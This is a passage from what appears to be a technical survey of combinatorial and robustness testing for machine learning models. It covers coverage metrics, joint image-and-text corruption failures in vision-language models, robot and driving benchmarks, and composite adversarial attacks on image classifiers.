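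Researchers can test whether a factor matters by leaving some of its levels out of the training data and measuring how much the model's performance drops. In the 2024 slides, Lanus and colleagues report such an experiment on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images. Leaving out levels had a clear effect on the F1 score, which reflects both missed planes and false alarms, when the factor was landscape type (p = 0.0002) or hour of day (p = 0.0012), but not when it was the satellite's viewing angle (p = 0.37).

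### How often each combination appears

One test is enough to expose a software fault that a combination triggers every time. But a model learns from repeated examples, so one example of a combination may hardly affect it. For instance, a dataset could contain 499 photographs of huskies in cities, 499 of wolves in snow, one of a husky in snow and one of a wolf in a city. Its coverage of animal and background pairs is 100%, but a rule that labels every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a husky is still correct for 99.8% of the photographs.

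Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed measures of how often each combination occurs in the training data, which they call frequency coverage. In a pilot study on an open dataset, they tested how imbalance between combinations, or skew, affected several classical machine learning algorithms. Skew sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. The usual methods for ranking features by importance did not predict which combinations would be sensitive to skew, and adding more data did not always remove its effects.

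The husky example suggests one reason more data may not help. If a collector gathers ten times as many photographs in the same way, the 10,000 photographs will include only ten huskies in snow and ten wolves in cities, and the snow rule will still be right 99.8% of the time. The example also suggests how skew could raise a score, since a model that uses the snow rule will score well on a test set with the same imbalance.

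A more direct remedy is to add the missing combinations. Ahamed and colleagues looked for northern images with combinations absent from the southern images used to train the model. Fewer than 100 images had a missing pair, so they used combinations of three to five factors. When they added the 395 images with missing four-way combinations that included the label and retrained the model, accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96.47%. Adding 395 random northern images instead gave 94.90%, and even adding 879 gave 96.15%.

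But the two methods were evaluated on different test sets. Targeted selection moved all the images with missing combinations into the training set, while random selection left about 380 of them in the test set. If the model retrained on randomly selected images got just under half of those wrong, and the two models were equally accurate on all other images, that would explain the whole difference between 96.47% and 94.90%. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest holding back some of the targeted images for testing.

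Cody and colleagues had less success with a similar remedy when they fine-tuned their digit classifier for rotations of 60°, 75° and 90°. Training only on images with new pairs did not help, and mixing such images into a random sample worked worse than using the random sample alone. Training on images from the same regions of the autoencoder's space did help, whether or not those images contained a new pair. The researchers suspect that images with new pairs are edge cases, and that training on isolated edge cases distorts how the model handles ordinary digits.

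They had better results when they planned for variety from the start. One classifier was trained on 9,000 digits at 15°, and another on 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. Both scored 99% at 15°. On 30,000 digits at 30°, 45° and 60°, the first was right on about 73% and the second on about 85%. The set difference was similar for both, at 7.8% and 7.0%, but the number of test images containing a new pair fell from 1,337 for the first classifier to 232 for the second. The second classifier also had more training images, including some at one of the test angles, so its higher accuracy cannot be attributed to coverage alone.

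### When the inputs have no labelled factors

All of these counts need a list of factors and, for every input, the level of each factor. People can write the list by hand. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* does this for driving scenes, with a model that separates the basic context of a scene from its visual appearance. A combinatorial testing tool then generates test sets with guaranteed coverage of that model. Writing the list takes expert time, and any factor the experts forget is missing from every count.

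Another solution is to learn the factors from the data. Input distribution coverage takes them from the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder trained so that its compressed numbers roughly follow independent bell curves. To measure a test suite, a tester encodes each image, notes which interval each of its numbers falls in, and counts the combinations of intervals. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) turned this measurement into a generator of tests, CIT4DNN, which works as follows:

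1. Train a variational autoencoder on the data. For MNIST it described each digit with nine numbers, and for photographs of house numbers with 30.
2. Divide the range of each number into 20 intervals that are equally probable under the bell curve. Each number is now a factor with 20 levels.
3. Build a covering array for all three-way combinations of intervals.
4. For each row, pick a point inside the chosen intervals and have the autoencoder's second half, the decoder, turn it into an image.

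Nine numbers, each divided into 20 intervals, have up to 84 × 20³ = 672,000 three-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the feasible ones with 14,658 images, while random sampling needed about 100,000. A tester can reuse the covering array for any dataset whose autoencoder has the same number of dimensions, or shuffle the array's columns to get a new set of images.

CIT4DNN can also restrict the tests to rare inputs. A point's distance from the center of the latent space determines how typical it is, so the method keeps only combinations that can occur at unusual distances. On MNIST, CIT4DNN covered all of these combinations in 74 seconds. Random sampling produced 1.5 billion candidates in an hour, but only about 158,000 were rare enough, and they missed 12% of the combinations.

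Dola and colleagues counted a fault whenever two models trained on the same data disagreed about an image. For models that output an angle, the two answers also had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. On MNIST, 5% of ordinary test images and 20% of the rarest ones revealed a fault. The rate rose less for pictures of clothing, from 24% to 27%, and stayed at 6% for images from a driving simulator.

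Disagreement is an imperfect sign of error because it misses every image that both models get wrong in the same way. It can also count as an error an image too distorted to have a right answer, and such images are more likely among rare ones. Dola and colleagues expect inputs too far from the center to stop resembling the training data, but have not yet established where that happens.

The method also depends heavily on the generator. Dola and colleagues measured the share of real test images that had at least one generated image close by. It was 90% for aircraft runway images but only 27% for the driving simulator. A test suite can therefore cover 100% of the combinations in the latent space and still contain nothing like most of the real images. A generator trained on the husky and wolf photographs might also be unable to produce a husky in snow. That combination would then be missing from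 the tests, and the coverage score would not show the gap.

### Combinations of neuron states

A tester with access to a model's internals can instead count combinations of neuron states, which needs neither labelled factors nor a generator. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCT, which treats each neuron as a factor that is on if its output is above zero and off otherwise.

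Suppose a layer has four neurons, and four test inputs put them in the states 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. The layer has six pairs of neurons with four possible combinations of states each, or 24 in total. The first and third neurons always match, and so do the second and fourth, so each of those two pairs shows only two combinations. The inputs therefore cover 20 of the 24, or 83%, which DeepCT calls dense coverage. Its stricter score, sparse coverage, is the share of neuron pairs that show all four combinations. Here, four of the six pairs do, so sparse coverage is 67%.

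To raise coverage, DeepCT picks a missing combination and uses a linear programming solver to look for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. Ma and colleagues tested this on two small networks trained on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They first altered each of 1,000 images at random 10,000 times, which exposed an error in at least one network for 266 images. They then ran DeepCT on 50 of the other 734 images, and it found adversarial examples for all 50 in both networks. It only had to target the first hidden layer, and used an average of 4,073 tests per image for one network and 8,547 for the other.

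These results show that DeepCT finds errors that random noise misses, but they don't show that coverage is the reason. Random testing had already failed to find errors on the 50 images, so its score was zero from the start. DeepCT also had a solver that searched for small, precise changes. A fair test of coverage would give the same solver other targets and compare the number of errors found.

The main objection comes from a 2019 critique by Li and colleagues, which Cody and colleagues quote. Li and colleagues argued that most of the possible combinations inside a network arise only from adversarial inputs, so even a good suite of natural images covers few of them. In their initial experiments with natural images, a test set's structural coverage (its coverage of the network's internal states) was not correlated with the number of errors it exposed.

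Cody and colleagues reply that their MNIST results "clearly falsify" those experiments. They avoid the first problem by comparing two sets of natural images with each other instead of with everything possible. But their factors describe the images, and they measured no neurons. They argue that examining the data amounts to examining a network's input layer, yet their factors include the digit's label and a region in a separate autoencoder, and neither is a state of the classifier. So their results support measuring the coverage of inputs but do not refute the finding about neurons.

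Kuhn also prefers to measure inputs directly, because it is unclear how closely neuron coverage relates to accuracy. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, which reviewed 89 papers published up to April 2025, still lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

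## How often models that pass single-change tests fail on joint changes

Coverage measures which combinations a test suite contains, but not how often a model fails on them. Wan and Wang measured failures on questions about photographs by running every combination in a fixed library. Their test used 1,500 questions about 1,065 images from three public datasets. They damaged each image in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typing slips, neighboring-key errors, text-scanning errors, spacing or punctuation errors, and stray capitals), each at four strengths.

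Each question therefore has 441 tests: the clean input, 20 image-only changes, 20 text-only changes and 20 × 20 = 400 joint changes. Four openly available models produced 2,646,000 answers across these tests. To isolate joint failures, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on the clean input and under all 40 single changes. They call a question affected if the model then answers incorrectly under at least one of the 400 joint changes.

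| Model | Correct when clean | Also passed all 40 single changes | Joint tests failed by those questions | Affected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 620 | 145 | 1.05% | 89 (61%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1,037 | 550 | 0.30% | 117 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,072 | 540 | 0.51% | 155 (29%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 1,134 | 658 | 0.42% | 170 (26%) |

Single-change tests caught most of the fragile questions. Of the 1,072 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly on clean inputs, it failed 532 under at least one single change. It failed another 155 only under joint changes, and it answered the remaining 385 correctly in every test.

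### Failures per record and per question

The last two columns of the table count the same wrong answers, one per record and the other per question. Qwen2.5-VL was given 400 joint tests on each of 540 questions, which makes 216,000 records, and it got 1,111 of them wrong, or 0.51%. These errors fell on 155 of the 540 questions, or 29%. A question counts as affected if the model fails even one of its 400 tests, so a low failure rate per record can affect many questions.

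The same failure rate per record can correspond to very different failure rates per question. The 1,111 failures could all have come from three questions that failed nearly every joint test, which would be only 0.6% of questions, or they could have been spread over every question, with two or three on each. If every record had failed independently with the same probability, about 87% of questions would have had at least one failure (1 − 0.99486⁴⁰⁰). The real figure is much lower because the failures cluster, averaging seven per affected question.

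If someone sends one of these questions once, with a randomly chosen combination from the library, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.5%. The 29% figure matters to an engineer who wants a particular request to work in whatever condition it arrives. It grows with the size of the library, because every extra test is another chance to fail. When Wan and Wang counted only three kinds of image damage and three kinds of text damage, it fell to an average of 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL.

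Average accuracy can also rank models differently from how often they fail joint tests after passing the clean and single-change versions. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 67.3% of all joint tests and LLaVA on 66.6%. But among the 141,396 joint tests whose clean and single-change versions all four models had passed, Qwen2.5-VL failed 0.62% and LLaVA 0.22%.

Updating a model can make it fail on questions that the older version answered correctly. Qwen3-VL was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL on clean, single-change and joint tests, but it failed at least one test on 78 of the 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly under every condition. Of those 78 questions, it failed 10 on the clean input, 32 under a single change after passing the clean test, and 36 only under joint changes.

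### What a passing test suite leaves out

Nobody would run 400 joint tests on every request in practice. An engineer might run only the 25 strongest, which pair each kind of image damage with each kind of text damage at full strength, and accept the requests that pass. Because Wan and Wang already had every answer, they could replay this shorter suite and count what it missed. They used two measures:

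discovery = affected questions that fail the suite / all affected questions

residual failure = affected questions that pass the suite / all questions that pass the suite

For Qwen2.5-VL, the 25 strongest tests found 92 of the 155 affected questions (59%). The engineer would accept the 63 they missed along with the 385 questions that never fail, so the residual failure is 63 of 448 accepted questions, or 14%. For Qwen3-VL, it is 63 of 551, or 11%. A longer suite of 100 tests, with equal strengths on both sides, lowered these rates to 8% and 7%.

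The same suite can look quite different depending on whether we measure the share of vulnerable questions it finds or the share of questions that pass it but still fail elsewhere. On BLIP-2, the 25 strongest tests found 54% of the vulnerable questions, not much less than on Qwen2.5-VL. But so many of BLIP-2's questions were vulnerable to begin with that 42% of those that passed the 25 tests still failed elsewhere.

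Because Wan and Wang generated new text errors at each strength, a question can pass at full strength and fail at a lower one. Of the failing questions that the strongest tests missed for Qwen2.5-VL, more than half failed when the image damage stayed at level 4 and the text damage dropped to level 3. This suggests that which letters are wrong matters, as well as how many. The library contains only one set of errors for each question, kind and strength, and a second set at full strength would probably expose more failures. The residual failure figures therefore leave out failures that a different set of typing errors would have triggered.

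### Choosing 25 joint tests

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question. The table gives the percentage of affected questions that each method found.

| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46 | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 51 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest first | 61 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

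(Strongest-first finds 65% here for Qwen2.5-VL, and not 59%, because some tests duplicate others. A short question may come through the typing-error generator unchanged, for example. In this comparison, Wan and Wang skipped duplicates and went further down the list until they had 25 different inputs.)

Choosing tests at random works as well as it does because the failures are clustered. If a question fails 1 of 400 joint tests, 25 random tests have a 6% chance of finding a failure, compared with 37% if it fails 7.

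The covering arrays vary four factors, the kind and strength of the image damage and the kind and strength of the text damage. A 25-test pairwise array and the 25 strongest tests both pair each kind of image damage with each kind of text damage exactly once, so they differ only in how strong the changes are. The array has to cover all four strength levels, so most of its tests use milder changes, which cause fewer failures. On every model, the 25 strongest tests found more failures than even the best of the 64 arrays.

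These questions had already passed every image-only and text-only test. Wan and Wang found that the remaining failures tended to need a particular kind and strength of damage in both the image and the text, which is a four-way combination. The array's guarantee would have helped if two of the four factors had been enough to cause a failure, for instance if heavy blur broke a question whatever was wrong with the text.

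The learned order ranks the 400 joint tests by how often they made the other three models fail. Wan and Wang built it from one set of images and tested it on another, so it could not rely on the particular typing errors that had caused failures before. Ranking by the target model's own past failures was only slightly better for the Qwen models, at 81% for each. The models evidently share many weaknesses. For example, blur with neighboring-key errors was the worst pairing for both Qwen models, which failed 4.0% and 2.4% of those tests after passing the matching single-change tests.

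Running only ten tests per question found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions in the learned order and about 30% in strongest-first order. Tie-breaking may explain part of that gap. All 25 full-strength tests rank equally in strongest-first order, and Wan and Wang ordered ties by name, so the first ten may use only two of the five kinds of image damage. For BLIP-2, which had only 89 affected questions, the learned order's advantage at 25 tests was within the margin of error.

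The learned order also lowers residual failure. After 25 tests, residual failure for Qwen2.5-VL was 7.5% with the learned order and 12.3% with strongest-first. But the learned order saves queries only for someone who already has the other models' results, which took between 327,000 and 420,000 queries to collect. Testing 300 new questions under every condition would take about 77,000 queries, so an engineer without those results would do better to run the whole library.

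### Checks on the failures

To check whether the joint failures of the two Qwen models were due to chance, Wan and Wang reran all of them, and 90% failed again. At least one failure recurred on 151 of Qwen2.5-VL's 155 affected questions and on 161 of Qwen3-VL's 170. They also reran an equal number of joint tests that the models had passed on the same questions. Only 3 of 1,111 failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 7 of 1,098 for Qwen3-VL.

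Those last numbers, 0.3% and 0.6%, are close to the share of joint tests that initially failed. The passing tests came from affected questions, which are probably more fragile than most. Still, Wan and Wang did not rerun the whole library, and a second run might add new failures as well as remove old ones, so the affected share could rise or fall.

Grading is the other possible source of error. Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the same family as two of the tested models, graded every answer that did not directly match a reference answer. Wan and Wang reviewed by hand 71 failures on questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single grading mistake would change the question's status. They confirmed 57 and found four in which the grader should have accepted the answer. The other ten involved disputed wording or problems with the input. These mistakes cannot explain much of the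 result. Even without the questions that failed only once, 22% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions and 20% of Qwen3-VL's would still be affected.

The larger uncertainty is whether the figures apply to stronger models. Wan and Wang tested four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and warn that larger models may behave differently. Using their tool VLTest, Duan and colleagues also found joint failures in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across these and Qwen3-VL, they confirmed between 112 and 250 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests. To exclude chance failures, they counted a failure on a commercial model only if it recurred in at least three of five further runs.

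That is more than ten times the rate per record that Wan and Wang found for any of their models, but the two studies measured different things. VLTest rewrites whole sentences and alters large parts of an image, and it starts with pairs of changes that the model has handled one at a time. Wan and Wang discarded every question that failed any of 40 single changes, which removed the most fragile ones. Neither study tested a current frontier model.

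### Robot policies

Joint changes have produced much larger drops in robotics. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It applies 42 kinds of change to simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a book in a caddy. Some changes are in place from the start, and others happen while the robot is working. The researchers tested five policies on 20 combinations of two or three changes.

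Three of the combinations reduced success to between 9% and 13% for every policy. All three include an altered opening, meaning the container's fit or position has changed. The table gives the percentage success rates for two of them. "Mistimed gripper" means that commands to the arm and the gripper arrive with different delays.

| Policy | Altered opening | New object color | Mistimed gripper | Opening + color | Opening + gripper |
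|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 94.2 | 69.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| π0.5 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 83.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| FastWAM | 80.3 | 91.2 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5 | 99.2 | 81.7 | 12.9 | 11.7 |

The third combination adds a new table texture to the altered opening and mistimed gripper. Success was between 10.0% and 12.9%, compared with 88% or higher when only the texture changed.

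The benchmark summarizes such results with the *weakest-single gap*, the success rate under the combination minus the lowest success rate under any one of its changes:

gap(C) = p(C) − min p(c), over all changes c in C

For π0.5 with an altered opening and a new color, the gap is 12.5 − 70.0 = −57.5 points. A negative gap does not by itself prove that the changes interact, a limitation noted in the benchmark's paper. If two changes each leave 80% success and their failures are independent, success under both would be 64%, a gap of −16 points.

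The drop for π0.5 is far too large for independent failures to explain, since independence would give a success rate of 65%. If the runs under each condition start from matching scenes, the success rates alone show that joint failures occurred. The altered opening makes 30% of runs fail and the new color 7.5%, so at least 62.5% must succeed under each change separately. Only 12.5% succeeded with both changes together, so at least half of all runs were joint failures. This does not establish an interaction, since additive damage can have the same effect.

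These numbers are also suspicious because five policies built in different ways all scored close to 12.5% on three different combinations. A policy would score exactly 12.5% if it always succeeded at one of the benchmark's eight test tasks and always failed at the other seven. The combined changes may have made seven of the tasks impossible, or nearly so, for any policy. Human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks to make sure a robot could still complete them, but each of those had only one change. Results for each task would show whether the policies failed the same seven tasks every time.

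Other combinations were much less damaging. With a resized object on a new table texture, the success rate was 74% to 83%. In one case, adding a second change raised the success rate. It was 15% to 21% when an object blocked the place where the robot had to put something down, but 60% to 81% when the robot's joints were also suddenly displaced. The displacement may have changed when, or whether, the blocking object appeared, since the benchmark triggers both events at set points in the task. It is unlikely to have made the task itself easier.

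Changes can also interact without causing failures that single-change tests would miss. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimates how much a robot's risk of failure would fall if someone undid one of several changes. For the policy OpenVLA under altered lighting and an altered camera view, fixing the lighting alone lowered the risk by 0.04 and fixing the view alone by 0.19, but fixing both lowered it by 0.86. This is more than the sum of the separate effects because either change alone was enough to make the robot fail, so single-change tests would have revealed both problems. The effects on π0.5 were mostly additive, so whether two changes interact depends on the policy as well as on the changes.

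### Driving and medical images

Self-driving cars that handle changes separately should be likely to handle them together, because they combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and if one sensor fails, the other may make up for it. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a simulator to run Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. They counted a safety violation, such as a collision or running a red light, only if the car drove the same scenario safely without the fault.

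They also tested cases where one cause, such as a bumpy road, sleet or a bright light, disrupted both sensors. When the sensors lost different parts of the scene, Apollo could often use one to fill in what the other had missed. Under strong light, both lost the same information, and violations became much more frequent.

This experiment cannot show how many of the violations were joint failures. A violation is a joint failure only if the runs with each fault alone are safe, but Tian and colleagues compared each run only with a fault-free one. Many of the single-fault runs would have been unsafe. In 100 scenarios, strong light on the LiDAR alone caused an average of 66 violations, and an overexposed camera alone caused 28.

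Few other driving studies test combined faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) compares nine earlier surveys, benchmarks and testing tools, and finds that three cover combined faults in part and none cover them fully. The software released with the paper can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data, but the paper illustrates the effects with example images and does not measure how driving models perform. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that its model, which adjusts how much it relies on each sensor, keeps its accuracy when heavy fog, snow and motion blur affect camera and LiDAR together. As with Apollo, average accuracy cannot show whether the model would have detected the objects it still misses if only one of the changes had been present.

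Training on single kinds of damage may also help with mixtures. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning from damaged images, includes six realistic mixtures, such as night photography and a wet, moving lens. A model without special training averaged 37.0% on them. After training on damaged images, it improved, most of all on hazy long-distance views, compressed portraits, and motion blur with poor focus. The mixtures are fairly mild, since only one kind of damage in each is at its usual strength and the rest are weaker.

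There is less evidence from medical imaging. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline structures in MRI scans. It applies eight kinds of damage to the scans at five strengths, but only one kind at a time. That makes 40 conditions, and testing every pair of kinds at every combination of strengths would add 700. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) also applies only one kind of damage to each image, at a set severity. Three radiologists helped set the severity levels by marking, for each kind of damage separately, where diagnosis becomes difficult but remains possible. A benchmark that combined noise with motion blur would therefore need radiologists to judge the combinations too.

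## Searching for failing combinations and predicting untested ones

Wan and Wang could count every joint failure in their library because they ran all 441 versions of each question. Each extra factor multiplies the number of versions, and even a complete run doesn't test strengths between the chosen levels. A tester who can run only some combinations can search for the most harmful ones, or run the small ones and use the results to predict the large ones.

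### Searching with the model's gradient

A tester who has a model's weights can compute its gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if, say, the image became slightly brighter. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, use gradients to search for combinations of up to six changes that fool an image classifier. They call this a composite adversarial attack. It needs a photograph, its correct label and a permitted range for each change:

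| Change | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | any shift around the color wheel |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Contrast | pixel values multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | −0.2 to +0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Rotation | up to 10° either way |
| Pixel noise | up to 8/255 per pixel on small images, 4/255 on large ones |

The attack applies the changes one after another. For each visible change it picks a random strength δ within the range and then repeats this step:

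new δ = δ + step size × sign of the gradient, cut back to the range if it falls outside

The sign gives only the direction in which the model's error grows. Hsiung and colleagues' settings give a step size of 0.05 for brightness. If the search starts at +0.03 and the error grows with brightness, it moves to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18, and then stays at the limit of 0.2. The search keeps the brightened image and looks for the worst contrast, rotation and so on in the same way, with ten steps for each. Pixel noise is similar, but each pixel has its own strength. The search stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

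Six changes have 720 possible orders, so the attack also searches for a harmful order. It keeps a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each change, and every row and column adds up to 1. A weight of 0.7 for rotation in the first row makes rotation the leading candidate to go first. To build a blended image, the attack applies all six changes separately at each position and averages the results using that row's weights. The blended image varies smoothly with the weights, so the gradient shows which weights to raise. The attack updates the table, rescales the rows and columns to add up to 1 again, and picks the order with the highest weights. It then repeats the search for strengths in the new order, for up to five rounds.

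Applying changes to images in a learned order rather than a random one raised the share misclassified by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and by about 7 on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In a test of pairs of changes on ImageNet, changing the contrast and then adding noise made one model misclassify 58.2% of the images it had initially classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise was added first. This is probably because noise added last is fitted to the image the model receives, whereas changing the contrast afterwards distorts the noise.

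The next table gives accuracy in percent for three ways of training the same network. "Noise" training adds adversarial pixel noise to the training images. "Composite" training adds composite attacks, a method that Hsiung and colleagues call generalized adversarial training.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Hue only | Noise only | Five visible changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
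| CIFAR-10, noise | 87.0 | 70.8 | 53.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, composite | 82.1 | 80.6 | 46.6 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, noise | 62.4 | 38.1 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, composite | 60.0 | 51.0 | 25.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

These 2022 results come from networks that are small by today's standards, but they show how much more damage combined changes can do than single ones. Hue was the most damaging single visible change for the noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, which still got 70.8% right. With all five visible changes combined, the model got 21.3% right, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their effects were independent.

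Many of these errors must be joint failures. Of the images that this model classified correctly when clean, the five single-change attacks caused errors on 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4%. Even if no image failed under more than one of these attacks, together they account for only 51.3% of the images. The composite attack caused errors on 75.5%, so at least 24% of the images failed only under the combination.

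That share is more like Wan and Wang's count of affected questions than their failure rate per record, because the attack needs only one harmful combination for each image. It doesn't measure how often such a combination would occur by chance. It may also be unfair to count some of the failures as errors, because color can matter for identifying an object. The largest hue shift, half a turn of the color wheel, hardly matters for telling a frog from a truck, but a much smaller shift could matter for telling an orange from a lemon.

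Composite training made the models much more resistant to combinations, but somewhat less accurate on clean images and under noise alone. Optimizing the attacks seems to matter. When Hsiung and colleagues instead trained a second network adversarially on images with random changes at random strengths, its accuracy under all six changes was 9.8%, compared with 21.9% for composite training. Composite training also takes a lot of computation, about three days on 64 graphics processors for the ImageNet model. The researchers started from noise-trained models because training from scratch was unstable.

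The same group built a public website and ranking, described in *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022). Visitors can adjust each change with a slider, reorder the changes and see how they affect a model's answer. The ranking orders models by their accuracy under all six changes and also shows their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of noise attacks. One CIFAR-10 model was 66.1% accurate under AutoAttack but only 4.9% accurate under all six changes. The top-ranked model, which was composite-trained, was 41.9% accurate under AutoAttack and 21.7% accurate under all six changes.

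Among ten leading models from an older ranking based on noise, the rank correlation between AutoAttack and the full composite attack was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that rankings based on noise alone are biased and incomplete. The examples support that conclusion, but the correlation adds little evidence, because with only ten models 0.38 is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a strong positive one.

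### When the gradient search misses a failure

A gradient search can miss failures within the ranges it searches. Hsiung and colleagues compared two searches over the same changes, one that set the strengths one at a time, as described above, and one that adjusted them all at once. The one-at-a-time search fooled the noise-trained CIFAR-10 model on 95.8% of the images the model had classified correctly, and the simultaneous search fooled it on 72.0%. A tester who ran only the simultaneous search would have counted 28% of those images as safe, when at most 4.2% were. The researchers suspect that adjusting more numbers at once makes the search harder.

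A gradient search was more successful than trying a fixed grid of strengths, which skips everything between its points, and it took less computation. With ten values for each of five changes, a grid has 100,000 points, while a gradient search with ten steps per change and five random starts needs 250 steps. But the gradient search can also step over a failure and end on a combination that the model classifies correctly. When Hsiung and colleagues switched off the rule that stops the search at the first error, the attack's success rate fell by about 2%.

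A gradient search can miss a model's failures when the gradient doesn't show which changes to the input would cause them, a problem called *gradient masking*. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist three kinds of pixel noise, using gradient-based attacks. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to about 50% under attacks that don't use gradients. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. A small change to a black pixel therefore had no effect, and the gradient was zero, even though a larger change would have passed the threshold and altered the answer.

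Restarting the search from other random points helps, and researchers often question results obtained without such restarts. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that some of Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might drop with random restarts, though their paper reports 20 to 40 restarts for its main gradient attacks.

### Choosing one attack or mixing several

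Most research on multiple attacks uses an easier test than the composite attack. The attacker applies only one kind of change to each image, though the kind can differ between images. The *union accuracy* is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every kind of change, each applied alone. *S2O* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single kind.

Even this is hard to achieve, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is sometimes impossible. Their example has two classes, and each input contains one strong clue, a single number that usually gives the class, and many weak clues that are reliable only in combination. Noise that shifts every number slightly can reverse all the weak clues but is too small to reverse the strong one. A large change to one number reverses the strong clue but leaves most of the weak ones unchanged. A model can rely on either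 type of clue, but no model does better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh then let the attacker mix two changes within a shared budget, for example 30% of the permitted noise with 70% of the permitted rotation. Whether mixing helps depends on the changes. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and that one kind of noise at full strength lowers it by D₁ and another by D₂. A mixture with share β of the first lowers it by

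βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂

which is never more than the larger of D₁ and D₂. So for such a model, resisting each kind of noise separately is enough to resist every mixture. This argument fails for rotation, because half the rotation can do more than half the damage. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in their example, mixing noise with rotation is strictly stronger than choosing between them.

They found the same pattern in trained networks. These are accuracies on 1,000 test images, for models trained against both changes:

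| Images | Changes | Attacker chooses one | Attacker may mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | two kinds of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

"Rotation" here includes small sideways and vertical shifts. Tramèr and Boneh treat the small drop in the last row as agreement with their theory. This test is also milder than the composite attack because its changes share a budget, while the composite attack can use the full range of every change.

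The strongest recent results mostly come from choosing among several kinds of noise rather than combining them. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published models and found that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several kinds of noise than under the single kind that such tests normally use. Averaging over the kinds of noise gave a drop of only 12.3 points, about half as large.

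Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network against each of two kinds of noise and connect the two by a path of intermediate networks. They select several networks along the path as specialists, and a small router chooses between them for each image. An attacker could try to make the router choose a specialist that is weak against the noise in use, so they exclude any network that performs too badly on the kind of noise it handles worst. Their method improved on the best earlier method's union accuracy by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, two image sets with a hundred classes each. *S2O* also reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10, for a smaller network.

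*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of attacks. Its method trains models against 21 attacks, including fog, snow, blur and three kinds of noise. Training against one attack often weakens a model against another, so the method chooses one attack at each training step according to how much it has recently helped or hurt resistance to the others. On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy under attack from 33.5% to 51.8%. A rival method reached 52.1% but took about 20 times as long. Each test image received only one attack at a time, so the scores don't show how well the models would handle fog and blur together.

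### Searching without gradients

A tester who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can't see the model's gradients. Some changes, such as the number of typing errors in a sentence, have no gradient even with full access to the model. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches a fixed set of configurations without gradients. The tool needs a model, a test set, a few factors with discrete levels, a measure of performance and a measure of how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals.

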